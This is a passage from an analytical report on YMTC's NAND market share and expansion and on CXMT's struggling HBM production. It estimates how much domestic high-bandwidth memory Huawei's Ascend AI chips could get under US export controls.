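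The higher figure also fits better with YMTC's revenue. Counterpoint gave YMTC 14% of NAND revenue that quarter (Park, 2026, *NAND Market Grows 70% in Second Quarter*). If YMTC had also shipped 14% of the bits, it would have earned as much per bit as the rest of the industry, which would be odd for a company that sells few of the most expensive products. With 16.5% of the bits, its average price would be 18% below everyone else's, within the 10–20% price advantage that TechInsights had earlier reported.

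### Why revenue lags behind volume

Counterpoint's August release ranked YMTC third by shipments but fifth by revenue, behind Micron, Kioxia and the two Korean firms. Its September table showed YMTC tied with Kioxia for fourth, so the exact rank depends on the decimal places.

The gap exists because YMTC sells mostly to consumer brands, and cloud companies pay far more per bit for server drives than consumers pay for phone and laptop storage. Server drives took 48% of all NAND bits in the second quarter of 2026, up from 26% a year earlier. Counterpoint estimates that YMTC had almost no server revenue in 2024 and expects servers to bring in about 39% of its revenue by 2028, according to 권.

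YMTC will find it hard to make progress outside China. The US Entity List restricts sales to YMTC, not purchases from it, so Tom's Hardware's *YMTC breaks into the top three NAND makers for the first time* overstates the list's effect when it says the list bars YMTC from the tests that Western server customers require. But testing a drive usually involves exchanging technical data, which the list can restrict, and a cloud company has little reason to depend on a supplier that the US government has singled out.

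### Checking the estimate against the accounts

In June, Counterpoint Research (2026) estimated that YMTC had 13% of a $46 billion market in the first quarter of 2026, or about $6 billion. *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진* (황, 2026) reports that the prospectus later put CCSH's revenue for the quarter at 47.04 billion yuan. This is $6.8 billion at about 6.9 yuan to the dollar, roughly the rate in that quarter. YMTC accounts for more than 90% of CCSH's revenue, so its own revenue was between $6.1 billion and $6.8 billion, or 13–15% of the market Counterpoint estimated.

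Counterpoint's first-quarter estimate was therefore close but slightly low. Counterpoint has since raised it. In its September release, it reported that YMTC's share was 14% in the second quarter, unchanged from the first.

TrendForce's figures for the same quarter were further off. Evertiq's *NAND Flash revenues surge 84% in Q1 as AI demand drives shortage* (2026) carries its table, which gives the five largest suppliers $38.9 billion in revenue and 90.9% of the market. That leaves $3.9 billion for everyone else, well below YMTC's revenue alone. Going by the accounts, YMTC should have ranked third, ahead of Kioxia at $5.96 billion. In August TrendForce limited its ranking to "publicly listed" brands, which excludes YMTC. The shares in that release imply $9.8 billion for the other suppliers, two and a half times the previous quarter's figure, so TrendForce has probably also raised its estimate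 of YMTC.

Some press figures were less accurate. TechNode reported first-quarter revenue of $2.6 billion alongside Counterpoint's 13% share, which would imply a world market of only $20 billion for the quarter. China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026) reported that revenue "exceeded 20 billion yuan", less than half the prospectus figure.

As with CXMT, most of the growth came from prices. CCSH's first-quarter revenue was three times its 2025 quarterly average, while YMTC's average NAND price was 2.7 times its 2025 level, according to TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026). These figures imply that volume was only about 9% above the 2025 average. The group's gross margin rose from 35.3% to 76.8%.

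### New factories and the move into DRAM

YMTC began building its third factory in Wuhan in September 2025 and was installing equipment by early 2026, according to the brokerage Guosheng Securities, cited by China Daily. Production should start in late 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that more than half of the equipment is Chinese, which meets a threshold set by Beijing. The rest probably includes the machines that are hardest to replace. YMTC plans two more factories after this one, which Guosheng expects to double its capacity.

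Guosheng also expected the third factory to lift YMTC's market share above 15% at full output. If Counterpoint's 16.5% figure is right, YMTC passed that level before the factory opened.

The company has more money than it used to. CCSH applied in August 2026 to raise 33 billion yuan in Shanghai, slightly less than its first-quarter net profit. It would spend 20.8 billion yuan on upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion on research, according to Caixin Global (2026). State-backed funds and local development bodies own most of the shares, so YMTC, like CXMT, may be able to keep expanding when prices fall.

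*YMTC targets global NAND lead by 2027* (Wang, 2026) reports that YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND supplier by the end of 2027. From its 16.5% share, YMTC would have to ship about 50% more to match Samsung's mid-2026 volume. At its recent growth rate of 22% a year, it would ship only about 35% more by the end of 2027. The target is conceivable because the large suppliers planned almost no new NAND capacity in 2026, but YMTC would need its third factory to start quickly and Samsung and SK Hynix to keep favouring DRAM. 권 gives a lower long-term goal of 20%.

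YMTC's plans for DRAM make the target harder to reach. Press reports have suggested that it will use about half of the new factory for DRAM, which would leave less capacity for NAND. YMTC has not confirmed this, and the spending plan in its prospectus centres on NAND and storage products. DRAM also needs different tools and a different process, and Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) forecasts no volume production in 2026. YMTC's experience with bonding may be more useful later, for DRAM designs that stack cells vertically.

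### What the controls delayed

The clearest effect of the US restrictions on YMTC was that it went about two years without a chip that had more layers. Its only new design between late 2022 and early 2025 had 160 layers, 72 fewer than the one before, while SK Hynix went from developing 238-layer chips to being about to sell 321-layer ones. The restrictions may not be the only cause. Memory prices collapsed in 2023 and YMTC didn't make a profit until 2024, so it had reason to slow down anyway. But a shortage of money would explain a pause better than a move to fewer layers.

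The controls also slowed YMTC's expansion. In early 2025 TechInsights still described the company as unable to extend its factories or import advanced tools, and construction of its third factory began only that autumn. YMTC gained share in the meantime, partly because rivals such as Samsung did not keep up their investment in NAND, which made YMTC's output a larger part of the total.

The controls did not keep YMTC below 128 layers, the threshold at which the equipment rules treat a NAND factory as advanced. Every new YMTC design that TechInsights has found since the listing has more than 128. The controls also gave YMTC a strong reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which now have a large customer willing to work through the faults in their machines. The quality of those machines is still uncertain. A teardown of a retail drive shows that YMTC can make a chip, but not how many it has to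 discard, and high prices in 2026 would have hidden poor yields. The third factory will be a harder test, because more than half of its tools are Chinese and it will have to run at full volume.

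## CXMT's high-bandwidth memory and China's supply for AI chips

CXMT began making HBM3E in small quantities in 2026, about two years after SK Hynix began mass production, and most of the HBM3E it makes doesn't work. Huawei has therefore relied mainly on foreign HBM stockpiled before the US ban and, in half of its 2026 chips, on other types of memory.

### Forecasts and outcomes

In February 2026 Grunewald and Akula wrote that CXMT was making HBM2, which Korean firms first produced in 2016, and that it planned to skip a generation, presumably HBM2E. CXMT had already sent HBM3 samples to Huawei, as DIGITIMES reported in October 2025 in *CXMT, Huawei align on HBM3 ahead of China's 2026 AI memory leap*. DIGITIMES expected large-scale HBM3 production in 2026. Zuhair wrote in *China's CXMT Ships Out HBM3 Samples to Huawei* that HBM3E would follow by 2027, while Patel and colleagues thought CXMT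 would probably manage it in 2026.

CXMT's HBM3 schedule then slipped. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) attributed the delay to technical barriers and "localization mandates", presumably pressure to use Chinese tools and materials. Mujtaba's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported a delay to the second half of 2026. By April, Korean media doubted that CXMT would meet even that date, according to Tsai's *CXMT HBM3 timeline slips, mass production unlikely in 2026*. A month later, Newsquawk's *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year* relayed another Korean report that 8-high HBM3 would still enter mass production in 2026. In June, Wang and colleagues found that CXMT was struggling to stabilize its supply of 8-high HBM3. They thought it might go straight to HBM3E, because customers would want more competitive memory in 2027.

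In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun small-scale production of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, meaning early runs before customers have approved the product. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the chip designer Cambricon were testing the memory and could use it commercially in 2027.

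In late October, Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) cited sources who put CXMT's yields at about 20–30%, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One source expected limited production to begin within two months. In tests, CXMT's memory performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than its HBM3E. In late November, no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume, according to Downing's *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (2026).

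| Forecast | Expected | Outcome by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | HBM3E likely in 2026 | Small quantities from August |
| DIGITIMES, October 2025 | HBM3 mass production in 2026 | No volume production |
| Tsai, April 2026 | HBM3 mass production unlikely in 2026 | Correct so far |
| Newsquawk, May 2026 | 8-high HBM3 mass production in 2026, 12-high in 2027 | No volume production of 8-high |

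The two-year figure understates CXMT's lag behind SK Hynix because it compares CXMT's trial runs with SK Hynix's mass production. If CXMT reaches mass production in 2027, the gap will be about three years, in line with the three to four years that Grunewald and Akula give. Meanwhile, Samsung and SK Hynix have moved on to HBM4, and in May and June 2026 they sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E, according to The Investor.

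### From wafers to stacks

The number of stacks CXMT can finish in a month is

$$S = \frac{W \times D \times Y_f}{n} \times Y_b$$

where *W* is the number of wafers, *D* the dies on each wafer, *Y_f* the front-end yield, *n* the dies in each stack and *Y_b* the back-end yield. For 8-high HBM3, Wang and colleagues use a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70%. They estimate that CXMT gave HBM about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and expect 30,000 at the end of 2026.

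The figure of about 500 dies per wafer is an assumption, based on dies of 125 square millimetres each on a standard 300-millimetre wafer. At the density of SK Hynix's HBM3, a 16-gigabit die would measure 100 square millimetres and a 24-gigabit die 150, so 125 is a reasonable middle size.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per month | 5,000 | 30,000 |
| Dies, at 500 per wafer | 2.5 million | 15 million |
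| Working dies (35%) | 875,000 | 5.25 million |
| Possible 8-high stacks | 109,000 | 656,000 |
| Finished stacks (70%) | 77,000 | 459,000 |

CXMT's cells are larger than SK Hynix's, so a wafer may hold fewer than 500 of the 24-gigabit dies used in HBM3E. With 400 dies per wafer, the results fall to about 61,000 and 368,000 stacks.

The two yields multiply to about 25%, the middle of the range that Reuters later reported for HBM3E. However, the Reuters figure may cover only the dies on the wafer. If it does, and CXMT lost another 30% in stacking, only 14–21% of its output would be usable.

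In Wang and colleagues' model, CXMT loses far more at the front end, where 65% of the dies fail, than in stacking, which they call the main obstacle. Stacking would matter more for taller stacks. If all the back-end losses came from bonding, a 70% yield for 8-high stacks would fall to about 59% for 12-high stacks, and CXMT would get 16% less usable memory from the same wafers.

### How much HBM Chinese firms could make in 2026

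Three forecasts of Chinese HBM output in 2026 look very different, partly because they count different things. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000–300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Grunewald and Akula expected all Chinese makers together to produce 7 million stacks, which they mislabelled "dies". Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will get enough domestic HBM for 240,000 of its newer Ascend 950DT chips, in a version that has four 24-gigabyte stacks.

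The 910C has eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. Using that size for the first two forecasts gives these totals:

| Forecast | Stacks | Gigabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 2 million | 32 million |
| Grunewald and Akula | 7 million | 112 million |
| Epoch AI | 960,000, in finished Huawei chips | 23 million |

Epoch's figure leaves out HBM that goes to other chip designers or into packages that fail. Epoch assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese maker that Epoch estimates produces a tenth as much HBM as CXMT. If 80% of the packages work, as Epoch assumes for earlier Ascend chips, CXMT and XMC together would have to make about 37 million gigabytes of HBM. That is close to the SemiAnalysis forecast and a third of Grunewald and Akula's.

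Timing probably explains much of the remaining gap. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches 30,000 wafers a month only at the end of 2026, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. A chip finished in December therefore comes from a wafer started in July, when the line was much smaller. Without these two adjustments, Epoch's estimate would be four times as large, about 960,000 chips. The stack formula gives nearly the same result. A full year at 30,000 wafers a month would make 5.5 million stacks, enough for about 940,000 working 950DTs after the same deductions.

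The 7 million stacks that Grunewald and Akula forecast would take about 38,000 wafers a month throughout the year at SemiAnalysis's estimated yields, but only 13,000 at SK Hynix's. To make that many, CXMT would need either much better yields or many more wafers. It could get the wafers by converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM, as described in the Korean report relayed by Newsquawk. But SemiAnalysis expects that share to be under 9% at the end of 2026 and to reach 20% only in 2028, so the report may describe a long-term target.

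Even the lower forecasts now look optimistic. If CXMT was still preparing for limited HBM3E production in late October, few of those wafers can end up in finished chips before 2027. Huawei could use HBM3 that CXMT made earlier, but the 950DT needs about 1 terabyte per second from each stack, and the HBM3 standard provides only 0.82. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to reach the required bandwidth with a custom design. Huawei ships HBM under its own name, but Downing notes that it has not named the source.

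### What Huawei used instead

Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million foreign HBM stacks by the time the US ban took effect at the end of 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung supplied 11.4 million directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Huawei 910C chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had 45 million gigabytes of stockpiled HBM left at the start of 2026, enough for 280,000 more working Ascend 910Cs. It assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile, or 166 million gigabytes. Huawei then made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with 64 gigabytes each and 610,000 910Cs with 128 gigabytes each, which used 122 million gigabytes if a fifth of the packages failed. Epoch adds 150,000 910Cs to the 280,000 because it thinks smuggled HBM replaced some of the stockpile in 2025.

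Its estimate for all of Huawei's 2026 production is:

| Chip | Units | Memory | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Not HBM, probably similar to LPDDR | 96 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, mostly from the stockpile | 55 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 23 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 8 |

The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans, but the split is much less certain. Epoch infers the smuggled quantity from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue and calls the result highly speculative.

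On these figures, domestic HBM goes into 16% of the chips and makes up 27% of the HBM. CXMT may matter more to Huawei as a supplier of ordinary memory than as a supplier of HBM, since Epoch thinks CXMT could be the source of the 950PR's memory. That chip reads its memory at up to 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's speed. Huawei intends it for "prefill", the stage in which a model processes the user's prompt. Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte the chip reads from memory, so slow memory matters less than when the model writes its answer.

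This substitution largely explains why SemiAnalysis's forecast for Huawei was too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall from 805,000 in 2025 to well under a million in 2026 unless Huawei obtained more foreign HBM. They dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading models or large-scale use. Epoch estimates that total production will nearly double, but that only 750,000 of the 2026 chips will have HBM, slightly fewer than Huawei made in 2025, so SemiAnalysis was roughly right about the HBM shortage.

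Other Chinese chip designers also need HBM, and CXMT cannot supply them all. Reuters reports that Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX have raised their AI chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs have risen. The memory maker JHICC produces some HBM2E, but TrendForce says the quantities are small and mainly for testing and niche uses.

### Supply in 2028 and 2030

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Its share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1% in 2025 to 12%.

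Epoch AI uses these numbers to compare Huawei with Nvidia, measuring output in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s that would provide the same peak computing power. It puts Huawei's total 2026 output at 880,000, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei would produce just under 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output that year.

More HBM helps Huawei in this model. Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Meanwhile, the computing power Nvidia pairs with each gigabyte rises from 2.7 times Huawei's to 9 times. Together, these ratios put Nvidia's total computing power at about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei does better when output is measured by memory bandwidth, reaching 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028.

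Epoch estimates that Huawei would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output even if it smuggled ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from domestic makers, which would cost more than $40 billion.

Epoch offers a rougher, deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese firms would start 2 million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million in other forecasts it cites. They would use 30% of these for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then produce 12–18 million H100-equivalents, or 12–18% of what Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028. Epoch also cites forecasts that CXMT will triple its capacity by 2030, whereas Counterpoint expects it only to double.

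### Export controls or better profits elsewhere?

Patel and colleagues argue that US controls caused the shortage. They estimate that Huawei could have produced more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had had enough HBM for every processor that Chinese factories could make. Those 5 million chips would need 40 million stacks of HBM, or 640 million gigabytes. That is about a fifth of all the HBM made in 2026, based on Epoch's estimates of Nvidia's HBM supply and its share of the world total. Huawei would have had to outbid other customers for it during a worldwide shortage, so 5 million is better read as an upper limit.

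The ban on imports still had a large effect. Samsung was willing to sell Chinese customers 7 million stacks in one month, more than CXMT could make in a year at the rate expected for the end of 2026. Reuters reports that Chinese chipmakers now pay several times the normal price through unofficial channels.

CXMT makes little HBM itself, which the ban doesn't explain, but ordinary DRAM offers the company much better profits. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.8 billion from roughly 960,000 wafers, or about $18,500 per wafer. At SemiAnalysis's yields, a wafer of HBM makes 15 stacks, which hold about 370 gigabytes at 24 gigabytes each. At $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI considers a very conservative price for smuggled HBM, the wafer would bring in only $5,500. CXMT would need about $50 a gigabyte to match its revenue from ordinary DRAM, before the extra cost of stacking.

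Technical difficulty is a better explanation for CXMT's slow start in HBM than high DRAM prices. CXMT lost money on ordinary DRAM in 2024, so it would have given up little profit by making HBM instead, yet it still had only about 5,000 wafers a month on HBM at the end of 2025.

CXMT's prospectus never mentions HBM, as Wang and colleagues point out. But CXMT had reportedly sent HBM3 samples to Huawei before it filed, so the omission doesn't mean it had no HBM plans. A company trying to stay off the Entity List has good reason not to disclose such plans. CXMT planned to spend RMB 20.5 billion on production lines and DRAM technology, some of which could help it make HBM dies.

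The equipment controls probably did little to limit HBM wafer output in 2026. Grunewald and Akula cite an analysis finding that CXMT has enough tools for HBM production through 2026 or 2027. Patel and colleagues write that CXMT can still buy tools for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers and use older, slower machines for bonding. The controls may have reduced yields more than wafer output, by keeping CXMT on an older process and pushing it towards less proven Chinese tools. They could also limit expansion once the stockpiled tools are in use.

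Beijing's push for self-sufficiency encourages CXMT to make HBM even when ordinary DRAM is more profitable. Wang and colleagues assume that government pressure will move more wafers to HBM, and CXMT's decision to start HBM3E production at such low yields is hard to explain by profit alone. If ordinary DRAM prices fell, CXMT would give up less profit by shifting wafers to HBM, but it would also have less money to absorb losses on HBM.
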